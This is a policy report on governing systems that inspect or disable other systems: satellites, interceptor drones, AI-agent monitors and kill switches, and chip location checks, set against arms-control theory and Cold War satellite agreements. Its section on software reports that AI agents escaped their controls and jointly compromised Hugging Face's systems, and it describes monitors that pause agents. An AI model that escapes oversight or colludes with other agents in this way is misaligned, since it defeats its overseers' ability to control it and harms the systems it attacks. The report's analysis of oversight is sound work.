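# Governing AI systems that can monitor and disable other AI systems

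## What it means for one AI system to monitor or disable another

Some AI systems can inspect, track or disable other AI systems. They include satellites that steer themselves towards other satellites, drones that hunt other drones, programs that monitor and halt AI agents (software that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision), and AI chips that can report their location or block themselves from running. These systems are hard to govern because the ability that makes one good at inspecting others often also makes it usable as a weapon.

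The Russian satellite Kosmos-2543 shows that monitoring and attack can be hard to tell apart even when no AI is involved. It flew close to a US government satellite, then moved near another Russian satellite and released an object there in July 2020. *Russia Tests ASAT Weapon, U.S. Says* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that US Space Command called this a weapon test, while Russia's foreign ministry said that an inspector satellite had examined a Russian spacecraft at close range.

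Both descriptions could fit the same satellite. A craft that can stay beside another to photograph it can also ram it, release fragments into its path, break it with a robotic arm or jam it. The Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that studies space security, lists these methods in *Russian Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). It judges that most Russian close approaches since 2010 match inspection and surveillance, but that the speed of this release, about 200 metres per second, points to a weapon. It also reports that Russia's inspection satellites and its suspected satellite-killers use the same body, thrusters and fuel tanks. The evidence for this is thin, a post by the analyst Bart Hendrickx on a spaceflight forum. If he is right, a photograph of a satellite's exterior might not show which kind it is.

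### Observing, tracking and disabling

Inspection capability is the ability to observe another system closely enough to learn what it is, what it does or whether it obeys a rule. Counter-capability is the ability to disrupt, disable or destroy another system, temporarily or permanently. The second definition widens one from space policy. *A Lexicon for Outer Space Security*, a glossary by Azcárate Ortega and Samson from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the Secure World Foundation, uses "counterspace" for anything that can deliberately deny, disrupt, degrade, damage or destroy part of a space system, reversibly or not. The term therefore covers both a jammer, whose effects are generally reversible, and a collision whose debris may stay in orbit for years.

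Tracking a system lies between observing it and disabling it. Observing means taking a reading of the system, such as a photograph or a log of an agent's actions. Tracking means continuing to take readings, so that the observer knows where the system is and what it has been doing. Disabling means stopping the system. One machine may do all three in a single flight. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026), the P1-SUN Long, an interceptor drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall, can detect an aerial target up to 800 metres away and, once an operator confirms, lock on, follow the target and destroy it.

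Whether a rule can permit tracking and forbid disabling depends on how far designers can separate the two. In orbit they can hardly do so, because a satellite that comes close to another is already a threat to it. Space.com's *Drone warfare in space* (2026) describes how four Russian satellites approached ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite, in May 2026, coming close enough to jam it, blind it with a laser or fire a metal dart at it. They could also have forced it to burn fuel to move away, which requires no weapon.

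Monitoring is easier to separate from disabling in chips. A server can locate a chip to within about 50 miles by sending it a signal and timing the reply, and this measurement does not stop the chip from running. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, makes this point in support of the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips. It quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's working, "such as a kill switch". But *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a second phase in which two US departments would study further functions, including throttling, that could become mandatory within two years. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since throttling a chip hinders it. Some technology policy experts had feared that location checks would lead to more intrusive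 controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package, which Congress had yet to pass.

### Four families of system

**Satellites.** A bodyguard satellite is a manoeuvring craft meant to watch and protect another satellite. Shield Space, a British start-up, plans swarms of up to 100 spacecraft the size of a microwave oven that would defend Western satellites with lasers, microwaves or projectiles. It has flown none of them, and its first trial, with two small craft, is due in late 2027. Samson and Brett (2026), in *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, find that more countries are interested in bodyguard satellites and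 note that these have co-orbital capabilities, which an attacker also needs. Satellites designed to attack others are not new. The Soviet "satellite fighter", in development from the 1960s, manoeuvred towards its target and exploded, throwing shrapnel with an effective range of 50 metres.

Civilian craft belong to this category too. RAND's *Strategic and Legal Implications of Emerging Dual-Use ASAT Systems* points out that an operator could repurpose a repair, refuelling or debris-removal craft to cause a collision. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Space logistics* (2025) reports that states are not confident that debris-removal technology will stay harmless.

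**Drones and other battlefield machines.** Ukraine uses interceptor drones against Shaheds, the attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in 2026 that one company's technology automates 95% of an interception, from launch to kill, and had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region (Censor.NET, *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*). He did not explain how the 95% figure was measured.

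The same capability can be used against an opponent's surveillance. Another Ukrainian interceptor, the JEDI Shahed Hunter, can also engage Russian Zala and Supercam reconnaissance drones, according to Dagens' *The JEDI Strikes Back*. For Ukraine that is self-defence. But if a state relied on reconnaissance drones to monitor a ceasefire line, such an interceptor would take away its means of doing so. Whether a given use counts as protective therefore depends partly on whose drone is shot down.

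**Software that acts on networks and AI agents.** OpenAI runs an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. OpenAI overhauled this procedure after AI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a tool that stops an agent by blocking the credentials it needs, and an operator can apply it to one request or to a whole company's account. An intruder who gained control of that tool could presumably halt a customer's legitimate agents just as quickly.

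**Chips and data centres.** Nvidia has built optional software that lets the owner of a fleet of AI chips check their health and inventory. The software also estimates each chip's rough location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Buyers fear a hidden function that would let a foreign government access the chip or switch it off. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about backdoors, which the company denies having. Nvidia also opposes built-in kill switches on security grounds. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them "single points of failure" that any adversary who finds them could exploit.

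An attacker can also strike the data centre where an AI system runs. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third facility in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited, and quoted an IT professor who explained that other centres can normally take over the work of one that fails. But Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the sites were still offline in September. Bombing a data centre is a crude way to disable a particular AI system, because it also hits the public bodies, universities and businesses that share the building, and the AI may keep running somewhere else.

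### Where AI enters

These systems may use AI to navigate, recognise targets, detect suspicious behaviour, or decide whether to act. A system may use AI for only one of these tasks and leave the rest to people or ordinary automation.

Navigation in orbit was automated early. A 2019 paper that outside researchers wrote for the Secure World Foundation already described a shift from servicing missions with astronauts to spacecraft that find and approach their targets with less human help. Shield Space's trial is meant to bring one spacecraft from 100 kilometres away to within 100 metres of another. The craft would pass through four stages of autonomy, the last of them "approximately" full.

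Systems that recognize targets need examples to learn from. UNIAN's *Дрони почнуть боротися з дронами* ("Drones will begin to fight drones"), which relays the New York Times, reports that SkyFall trained its system on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. It adds that in a demonstration for journalists, the software spotted a decoy Shahed long before the pilot did. Nobody has a comparable amount of footage from orbit, and Shield Space's chief executive, Graeme Ritchie, told Space.com that synthetic data is "just not quite good enough for space".

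In the software family, AI mostly does the detecting, as OpenAI's monitor does. For now, people make most of the decisions to act. UNIAN reports that a human makes the final decision to strike with the SkyFall drone, but according to Dagens, Ukraine's defence ministry says the JEDI can engage targets independently once deployed. OpenAI says it is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

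Speed is one reason designers keep moving in this direction. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster, jet-powered Russian drones can cut the time Ukraine's mobile fire groups have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds. A person can press a button in six seconds but can hardly weigh the evidence on the screen. Loss of contact is another reason. A satellite or drone that needs permission for each step becomes useless once an enemy jams its link, so Shield Space promises that its craft will defend a satellite even if controllers cannot reach them. A third reason is staffing. SkyFall says it could build 50,000 interceptors a month, but according to UNIAN the main problem is a shortage of trained operators.

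AI systems have demonstrably acted against other AI systems in only a few cases so far. OpenAI's monitor is one, since it is an AI system that watches another. Accounts of Ukraine's interceptors describe AI on the interceptor but mention none on the Shahed. In the attacks on military AI that RAND Europe examines in *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), the target is AI but the attacker may be a person. Some of the best-documented incidents, including those involving Kosmos-2543 and Kosmos-2612, have no known AI on either side. Kosmos-2612 approached the satellite ICEYE-X36 in October 2026 without the consent of its operator and for reasons that remain unknown, according to *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft*. These incidents are relevant to AI by analogy, because they show how governments react when they cannot tell whether a spacecraft is inspecting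 or attacking. That uncertainty would remain if software were flying the spacecraft.

### Limits, rules and the checking of both

A technology is dual-use when it has both military and civilian uses. Diplomats also apply the term to technology with both protective and hostile uses, and Azcárate Ortega (2022), then leading UNIDIR's research on space security, asked a UN working group to keep the two ideas separate. In her sense, a navigation satellite that guides both ambulances and missiles is dual-use. She calls a debris-removal craft with a robotic arm "dual-purpose" because its makers designed it for something benign but someone could use it against a satellite. She added that some delegations call such craft "capability neutral", because the arm poses no danger by itself and the difficulty is discerning the operator's intent. Most systems that inspect other systems raise the dual-purpose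 concern, though the term "dual-use" usually covers both.

Governments can respond with a capability limit, which restricts what a state may possess, or with a behaviour rule, which restricts what it may do with its possessions. Arms control can include either. *A Security Regime for Outer Space* (2022), published by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, defines arms control as a series of efforts to restrict, by mutual consent, the development, testing, production, stockpiling and use of certain weapons. A ban on production or stockpiling limits capability, while a ban on use governs behaviour. A ban on testing governs behaviour but also limits capability, since a state that may not test a weapon will struggle to perfect it.

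Capability limits are hard to apply to satellites because states have no agreed definition of a space weapon, as the UNIDIR lexicon records, and any satellite that can manoeuvre can collide with another. The Strategist's *The diplomatic rift in outer space* concludes that limits on hardware would only move the problem elsewhere, and prefers a precise, widely accepted account of which behaviour is acceptable. Such an account may be a treaty or a voluntary norm. States that break a voluntary norm risk their reputation, because other states can name and criticise them. But behaviour rules leave the hardware in place, so a state can follow a rule for years and then quickly break it. Some states also complain that "responsible behaviour", the phrase usually used for these proposals at the UN, is too vague to assess.

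Either kind of rule needs verification, the process by which one party establishes whether another is keeping an agreement. The lexicon divides it into monitoring, technical analysis of the data collected, and a judgement about compliance. States generally expect verification to deter cheating and to reveal significant breaches before these threaten their core security, but it does not have to catch every breach. How much monitoring that takes depends on how easily an observer can tell a military use of the technology from a civilian one. How much an inspection would expose depends on how widely the technology is used across a country's forces and economy. *Dual Use Deception*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, calls these two properties distinguishability and integration.

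The main question in governing these systems is whether rules can restrain their hostile use without also preventing inspections, which rely on monitoring too and may be needed to enforce the rules. A ban on approaching other states' satellites would keep away attackers, but also the craft best placed to photograph a suspected weapon. A ban on remote shutdown in chips would reassure foreign buyers, but it would rule out the chip that the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024, which would run only with a valid licence and so could cut off an AI system's computing power. A 2025 meeting at Wilton Park, a British conference centre for diplomacy, left open whether states can regulate capabilities in space at all and how anyone would verify the relevant capabilities and behaviours.

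## Theory: why an inspector is hard to tell from an attacker

A state that makes itself safer often makes other states less safe, even when none of them wants a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell an attacking posture from a defending one. The dilemma is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and the two postures look alike. A state that only wants safety must then arm in ways that frighten its neighbours, who cannot be sure of its aims. When the postures look different, a peaceful state can buy defences that threaten nobody, and a state that buys offensive weapons shows that it wants more than safety.

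A satellite stationed close to another comes near the most dangerous case, since it could strike with little warning and a guard may look just like an attacker. Scholars disagree about how much the advantage of attack matters by itself. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) presents a formal model of two states in which a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. The argument about inspectors relies mainly on Jervis's other variable, whether an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one.

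### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, the political scientists who wrote *Dual Use Deception* (2023), turned that variable into a distinction between military and civilian uses. They judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- Physical properties: a warship's heavy guns and armour set it apart from a merchant ship, while some biological agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic.
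- Development pathway: a state can hide a weapons programme more easily when the same equipment and manufacturing steps also lead to a civilian product.
- Doctrine and deployment: by the 1970s the superpowers kept military missiles in underground silos at remote ranges, while their space rockets stood on well-known launch pads.
- Speed of conversion: the longer it takes to turn a civilian item into a military one, the better the chance that someone notices.

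An inspector satellite does badly on three of these tests because it can look like an attacker, share its design, and become one just by changing course. It can do better on deployment, because a state can choose where to send its satellites and whom to tell beforehand.

Integration, the other property, has two attributes: the range of a technology's uses and the cost of each additional unit. Vaynman and Volpe rate it separately for armed forces and for the civilian economy. Integration matters because an inspector checking one item may learn about others that share its technology or are located nearby. An inspector confirming that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones also sees how the country would mass-produce military ones, and may learn trade secrets.

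Crossing distinguishability with integration gives four zones, into which Vaynman and Volpe sort the history of modern weapons.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | Permissive zone: best prospects for agreement. 2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970 | Detection constraint: agreement possible with intrusive inspections. 6 episodes, including nuclear technology |
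| Widespread use | Disclosure constraint: agreement possible with limited inspections or none. 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft | Dead zone: worst prospects. 5 episodes, including cyber weapons |

The data set covers 24 technologies but has 29 episodes, because five technologies changed enough over time to count twice. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol. Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral.

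That tally deserves some caution, because the same two people rated the technologies, the outcomes and the fit between them. They count motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary records no attempt by states to limit these vehicles, and states may never have wanted to. The dead zone and the permissive zone together contain only seven episodes.

The more persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed over time. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles and space rockets differed in design and were based in different places, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Other scholars credit better spy satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe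 respond by citing a 1971 US intelligence estimate that distinguished the two by their boosters and launch facilities, which suggests that the rockets had changed as well as the satellites.

Space technology changed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s, satellites did a few distinct jobs. In the 1970s, both countries developed craft that could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, while armed forces and businesses came to depend on satellites for many more tasks. The technology entered the dead zone, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

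### What an inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, examine the danger of inspection more closely. They call it the transparency-security trade-off: an inspection must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it exposes the inspected state to attack. Their model has two states. One may secretly arm, while the other watches for this and can respond with an attack or an arms build-up. Under a deal, the watching state makes concessions and withdraws them if it discovers that the other has been arming. When the watching state relies only on its own intelligence, a deal can hold if

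δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of trying to arm for one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the joint value a deal saves, G is what the arming state would gain from having the new weapons rather than being punished, and δ, a number below 1, discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward a cheating state stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is detected, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Better detection therefore makes a deal easier.

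Admitting inspectors raises τ. Coe and Vaynman prove that if this were the only effect, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. But inspectors also collect information that would help their own side in a conflict. A deal therefore requires a minimum level of openness, below which a state would gain by cheating, and a maximum, above which the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible.

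An innocent state may refuse inspection for much the same reason as a guilty one, so refusal is weak evidence of guilt. Iraq after the Gulf War is an example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a belief that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

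The severity of the trade-off depends on what the deal limits. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, are large, slow and few in number, so inspectors need to visit only a few sites. Turning that material into weapons is quick, needs little space and could happen at many military bases. To enforce a ban on the weapons work alone, inspectors would have to visit all of those bases.

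The problem is worse for inspector satellites. Human inspectors endanger a state mainly through what they learn, but a satellite's approach is itself a threat, so moving closer to improve detection also makes an attack more likely to succeed. Coe and Vaynman do not discuss this case, but their reasoning implies that states should prefer inspectors that cannot harm what they inspect, such as ground-based telescopes, wherever these can detect enough.

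### Where the four families fall

Vaynman and Volpe's data set covers complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them. Only some systems that can monitor or disable AI fit that description, so extending their findings to the rest is an inference.

| Family | Likely zone | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Dead zone | Vaynman and Volpe's own rating, for space technology since 1970 |
| Drones | Dead zone | Their own rating, for aerial drones since 2006 |
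| Software that acts on networks and AI agents | Dead zone | Their own rating for cyber weapons; an inference for monitors of AI agents |
| Chips and data centres | Dead zone, near its edge | An inference: they leave out components |

Their ratings end in 2020 and cover broad categories, so they do not separate an interceptor drone from other drones or a bodyguard satellite from other spacecraft. More fundamentally, knowing that a craft is military does not help an observer tell an air force satellite that photographs its neighbour from one that rams it, since both are military. The relevant distinction is still Jervis's older one between defence and attack.

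The placement of chips is the least certain. Vaynman and Volpe exclude microprocessors and other components, though they expect most of the excluded technologies would rate as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They add that states have had little to gain from limiting these technologies, which would explain the absence of agreements just as well.

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applies distinguishability to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT, and rates each ingredient separately. He rates algorithms very low, because companies guard the details and a finished model fits into relatively small files that someone could copy unnoticed. He rates training data low and computing power low to medium. Training a leading model uses so much electricity and water, and gives off so much heat, that satellites and other sensors might detect it,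 but their readings would not reveal whether the same chips were modelling the climate or a military campaign.

Hardware built for a particular military job gets a high rating, so by that measure an observer would learn more from a drone's airframe than from the model that flies it. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system. In 2009 it could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would have done little against Russia's longer-range ones, so the United States could deploy it against Iran without unduly alarming Russia. A more general model might learn to predict the paths of longer-range missiles too, which would make the system less reassuring to Russia, although the interceptors would also need changes. Similarly, an inspection craft that can only take photographs reassures its neighbours because it can do nothing else, and general-purpose software makes that limit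 harder to promise.

Vaynman and Volpe returned to AI in an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They place AI itself in the dead zone and reject an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because a check on an AI model could expose algorithms and training data that its owner uses everywhere, whereas a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a state's other forces. They also expect AI to move other technologies into the dead zone. An uncrewed warship needs no cabins or life support, so it can look more like a cargo vessel, and retraining software could cut the time needed to convert civilian machines from months to hours.

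The essay does not treat this as inevitable. Governments made missiles distinguishable by putting them in silos, and the essay proposes that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" whose members would give military AI a verifiable watermark or run it on distinct hardware.

The comparison with silos overstates how well watermarks would work. A silo protected the missile inside it, so each superpower had its own reason to build one, and a missile disguised as a space rocket would have been easier to destroy. A watermark doesn't benefit the system that carries it, so a state that wanted to hide a system could leave the watermark off and lose little, unless auditors already knew where to look. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their cartel would work only if any secret lead were short and the advantage from cheating limited. The 2025 essay concedes that if advanced AI gave the first state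 to build it a decisive advantage, the temptation to cheat could be too great for anyone to agree.

### What a notification rule could add

Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on behaviour for technologies in the dead zone, because an observer can see what a machine does without opening it. The drawback they name is that states can respond only after the damage has occurred. Some proposals for space would require operators to give notice before approaching another satellite, and a rule like that might provide earlier warning.

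An invented example shows why a satellite's close approach is weak evidence of hostile intent. Suppose that 10% of encounters between satellites involve a hostile operator. Hostile operators make a close approach in 90% of their encounters, and benign operators do so in 60% of theirs, because inspection, repair and refuelling all require it. Out of 1,000 encounters, the 100 hostile ones produce 90 approaches and the 900 benign ones produce 540. Hostile operators therefore make 90 of the 630 approaches, so seeing an approach raises the estimated chance of hostile intent only from 10% to about 14%.

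Now suppose that operators must give notice, and that benign operators fail to do so in only 5% of their encounters, or 45 approaches. If hostile operators never give notice, all 90 of their approaches are unannounced too, and the chance that an unannounced approach is hostile rises to 90 in 135, or about 67%. The rule makes hostile approaches easier to identify by changing how benign operators behave, even though the satellites themselves are as hard to tell apart as before.

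But a hostile operator can send a notice as well. The table keeps the other figures fixed and varies how often this happens.

| Share of hostile approaches announced | Chance that an unannounced approach is hostile | Chance that an announced approach is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0% |
| Half | 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 17% | 14% |
| All | 0% | 15% |

The rule loses almost all its value when nine in ten hostile approaches come with notice. If all of them do, it catches only careless benign operators. The middle of the table also shows a risk. When half of hostile approaches are announced, an announced approach looks safer than an approach did before the rule existed, and an attacker could use that as cover.

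Whether hostile operators would give notice depends on what they would lose by doing so. They would lose almost nothing by sending a bare message. But if a notice states the time, closest distance and purpose of the visit, the target has time to move away or train sensors on the visitor, and everyone can compare the actual flight with the plan. An attacker would then have to give up surprise or depart from its announced plan, and the departure would itself be a warning sign. Detailed notice is therefore more like the silo than the watermark, because imitating it carries a penalty.

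The starting estimate matters just as much. If only 1% of encounters were hostile, an unannounced approach would be hostile about 15% of the time, even if no attacker ever gave notice. A 67% chance of hostility may justify moving out of the way, but it is a poor basis for shooting, because one such approach in three is still innocent. If a bodyguard satellite decides for itself, someone must write the threshold for action into its software beforehand. With a threshold of 50%, the satellite in this example would ignore every approach without the rule and act against every unannounced one with it.

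In the theory of inspections described above, Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises false alarms of this sort, where compliance is mistaken for cheating. That may be a reasonable simplification for arms factories, but false alarms are a large part of the danger when satellites approach one another.

### Whether politics decides instead

Some writers think this focus on technology is misplaced. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, draws on *House of Cards*, a 1992 book in which the strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control must fail. The institute dismisses the hope that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals, and adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement. If the institute is right, a notification rule would bind only the operators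 who posed no threat, and better verification would merely document breaches that nobody punished.

States can also negotiate arms control for several reasons at once. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three, disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued a combination of them in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A state that negotiates for advantage may reject even a perfectly verifiable limit if it would lose more from the limit than its rival would.

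Vaynman and Volpe do not deny any of this. They ask what technology contributes when other things are equal, and the Cold War offers a rough test. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. Relations between the two governments were the same in both negotiations, so hostility cannot explain the difference by itself. The test is rough because each side may have wanted to keep its anti-satellite options more than its extra missiles, and a government that wants to keep a weapon has good reason to call a ban on it unverifiable. Much of the historical evidence relies on official complaints about verification, which may not be sincere.

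In her later book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman gives politics a larger role. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that states are more likely to make them when upheaval in a rival's domestic politics leaves them unsure what the rival wants. A state that is 90% sure its rival would cheat sees no point in a deal, but if it becomes less sure, it may risk one with intensive monitoring. A state that puts the chance of cheating at only 10% can manage with informal restraint, but if it becomes less sure, it hedges with a formal agreement and a modest exchange of information.

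A notification rule is a modest exchange of that kind. Vaynman's argument therefore suggests that such a rule is more likely between states that used to trust each other and have begun to have doubts than between open enemies. Open enemies would demand something more intrusive, which in orbit could mean the same close approaches that cause the alarm. The technological and political explanations are compatible, because technology limits which deals can work and politics affects whether anyone tries to make one.

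### What theory cannot settle

None of the 29 episodes concerns one AI system inspecting or disabling another, so placing such systems in the dead zone is a prediction based on their resemblance to older technologies. The histories of rockets and satellites show that a technology can change zones within about a decade. The theory explains whether states reach agreements, but not whether the agreements restrain anyone.

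Vaynman and Volpe's preference for rules on behaviour is less well supported than their account of the dead zone, because they offer it in their conclusion and do not test it. Their data set does include one encouraging precedent, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. But a satellite's close approach is easy to mistake for something else, unlike a gas attack. Whether giving notice of an approach would make enough difference depends on how often satellites approach one another, how many operators announce it and what the visiting satellites then do, all of which has to be learned from observation.

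## Past agreements: what they protected and what they failed to limit

Governments faced the problem of inspectors that could also be used as weapons almost as soon as they had satellites. They reached some agreements related to it and failed to reach another. Both outcomes are evidence of what rules can do, though none of these cases involved AI.

### The first satellite inspectors

In 1957 the US Air Force began planning a satellite inspector called SAINT. Its advocates feared that the Soviet Union would put nuclear weapons into orbit, and ground-based sensors could not yet make out a satellite's shape in enough detail to tell whether it carried them. *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* (Leitenberg, 1984) describes a craft that would carry radiation detectors and other sensors to within 50 feet of its target. Planners expected later versions to destroy satellites as well. The Secure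 World Foundation also describes SAINT as an inspector that could eventually become a weapon. Leitenberg expands the name as both "Satellite Inspector" and "Satellite Interceptor".

Leitenberg concludes that inspection was often a proxy for destruction because it was politically safer to propose. The Air Force also wanted a military role for astronauts, which inspecting satellites would provide. Soviet officials would have been right to suspect that SAINT was the first step towards a weapon, and that precedent gives other countries reason to doubt a government that now calls its satellite a harmless inspector.

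SAINT never flew. The Air Force cancelled its test flights in December 1962, after spending over $100 million on a project it had expected to cost $56 million. The command that would have operated SAINT had complained that an opponent could exhaust the system with cheap decoys, and that it could not disable what it found. Better ground sensors later took over much of the inspection work.

A weapon could also be adapted for inspection. Program 437, a nuclear-armed anti-satellite missile system on Johnston Island in the Pacific, briefly had a version that carried a camera instead of a warhead. According to The Space Review, the Air Force flew that version three times and succeeded once.

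The Soviet "satellite fighter", which began intercept tests in October 1968, is a less certain example of a single design meant to both inspect and attack. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1985), in *ASAT Arms Control*, records an American suspicion that the Soviet Union was developing a system to "inspect and destroy". Leitenberg notes that many writers mentioned inspection but none gave evidence for it. Moscow announced the flights as scientific research. Outsiders also disagreed about the results. NZPA-Reuter's *Talks aim to curb killer satellites* (1978) cited American experts who believed that the interceptors had twice blown up their targets, but Leitenberg writes that no test ever destroyed a target.

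The fear behind SAINT led to an agreement without inspectors. In 1962 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a separate ban on weapons in orbit because they thought the United States could not accept inspection itself and should not accept a ban without it. President Kennedy pursued the ban anyway. The superpowers declared in 1963 that they would not put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made this binding but did not provide for verification. US officials told the Senate that they could identify a hostile satellite by their own means. Agreement was also easier because neither side was giving up much. Pentagon analysts considered orbital bombs more expensive and far less accurate than ordinary missiles.

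### The 1972 rule on monitoring satellites

By 1972 both superpowers were using satellites to count each other's missiles. The two agreements they signed that year, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles, protected this practice. Each side promised "not to interfere with" the other's national technical means of verification, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. The promise applied as long as the other side operated these systems "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law".

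This rule restricted behaviour, and its scope was narrow. As the Office of Technology Assessment explains, it did not stop either side from developing, testing or deploying weapons that could destroy a monitoring satellite. It also protected only the systems that verified these agreements, so it did not cover satellites that supported troops in battle. The Soviet Union could therefore resume its interceptor tests in 1976 without breaking the rule, because its targets were its own satellites.

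The promise was easy to make because each side needed its own monitoring satellites and could retaliate against the other's. The satellites could also monitor from their own orbits and never had to approach anything that belonged to the other side. The rule therefore protected inspection from a distance but did not settle whether a state must tolerate an inspector that comes close.

Vague wording also helped, because it let negotiators protect reconnaissance satellites without describing them. The agreements never specified that "national technical means" included these satellites, and the United States did not publicly acknowledge having any until October 1978, according to the National Security Archive. But the wording left unclear which satellites the promise covered, because a satellite that counts missile silos can also help to target them.

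Neither superpower ever deliberately destroyed one of the other's satellites, but the rule may be only part of the reason. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, had successfully opposed anti-satellite missiles years earlier. He argued that satellites mattered far more to the United States than to the Soviet Union, which could learn much of what it wanted from the American press.

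SALT II, which the United States never ratified, repeated the promise not to interfere with the other side's monitoring satellites. START I, in force from 1994, combined that promise with on-site inspections (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*), and New START, signed in 2010, kept it. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, so verification depended more on satellites in the treaty's last years.

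New START expired in early February 2026, and its promise of non-interference lapsed with it. The White House spokesperson answered "Not to my knowledge" when asked whether the two governments had agreed to keep observing the treaty's terms (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Even if that deal existed, an unwritten agreement gives a satellite operator little to rely on.

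The six months ended without a successor agreement. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow and Washington had no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ["How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"], 2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November that they needed to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). This shared aim does not restore the protection for satellites.

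### The anti-satellite talks of 1978–79

The 1972 rule did not limit anti-satellite weapons themselves, and the Soviet tests of 1976 made that gap harder for Washington to ignore. In March 1977 President Carter suggested that both countries give up arming satellites and destroying observation satellites. He also sped up American military space programmes in case the talks failed. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in October his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, told the Soviet ambassador that the issue would significantly affect whether the Senate approved a new SALT treaty. A treaty that relied on satellites for verification would be hard to defend if the other side could shoot them down.

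Delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early in 1979, and in Vienna from April to June 1979. According to Leitenberg, by the Vienna round the American side mainly wanted a ban on tests, the dismantling of Soviet launchers, and verification. It also proposed that both sides suspend tests until January 1981.

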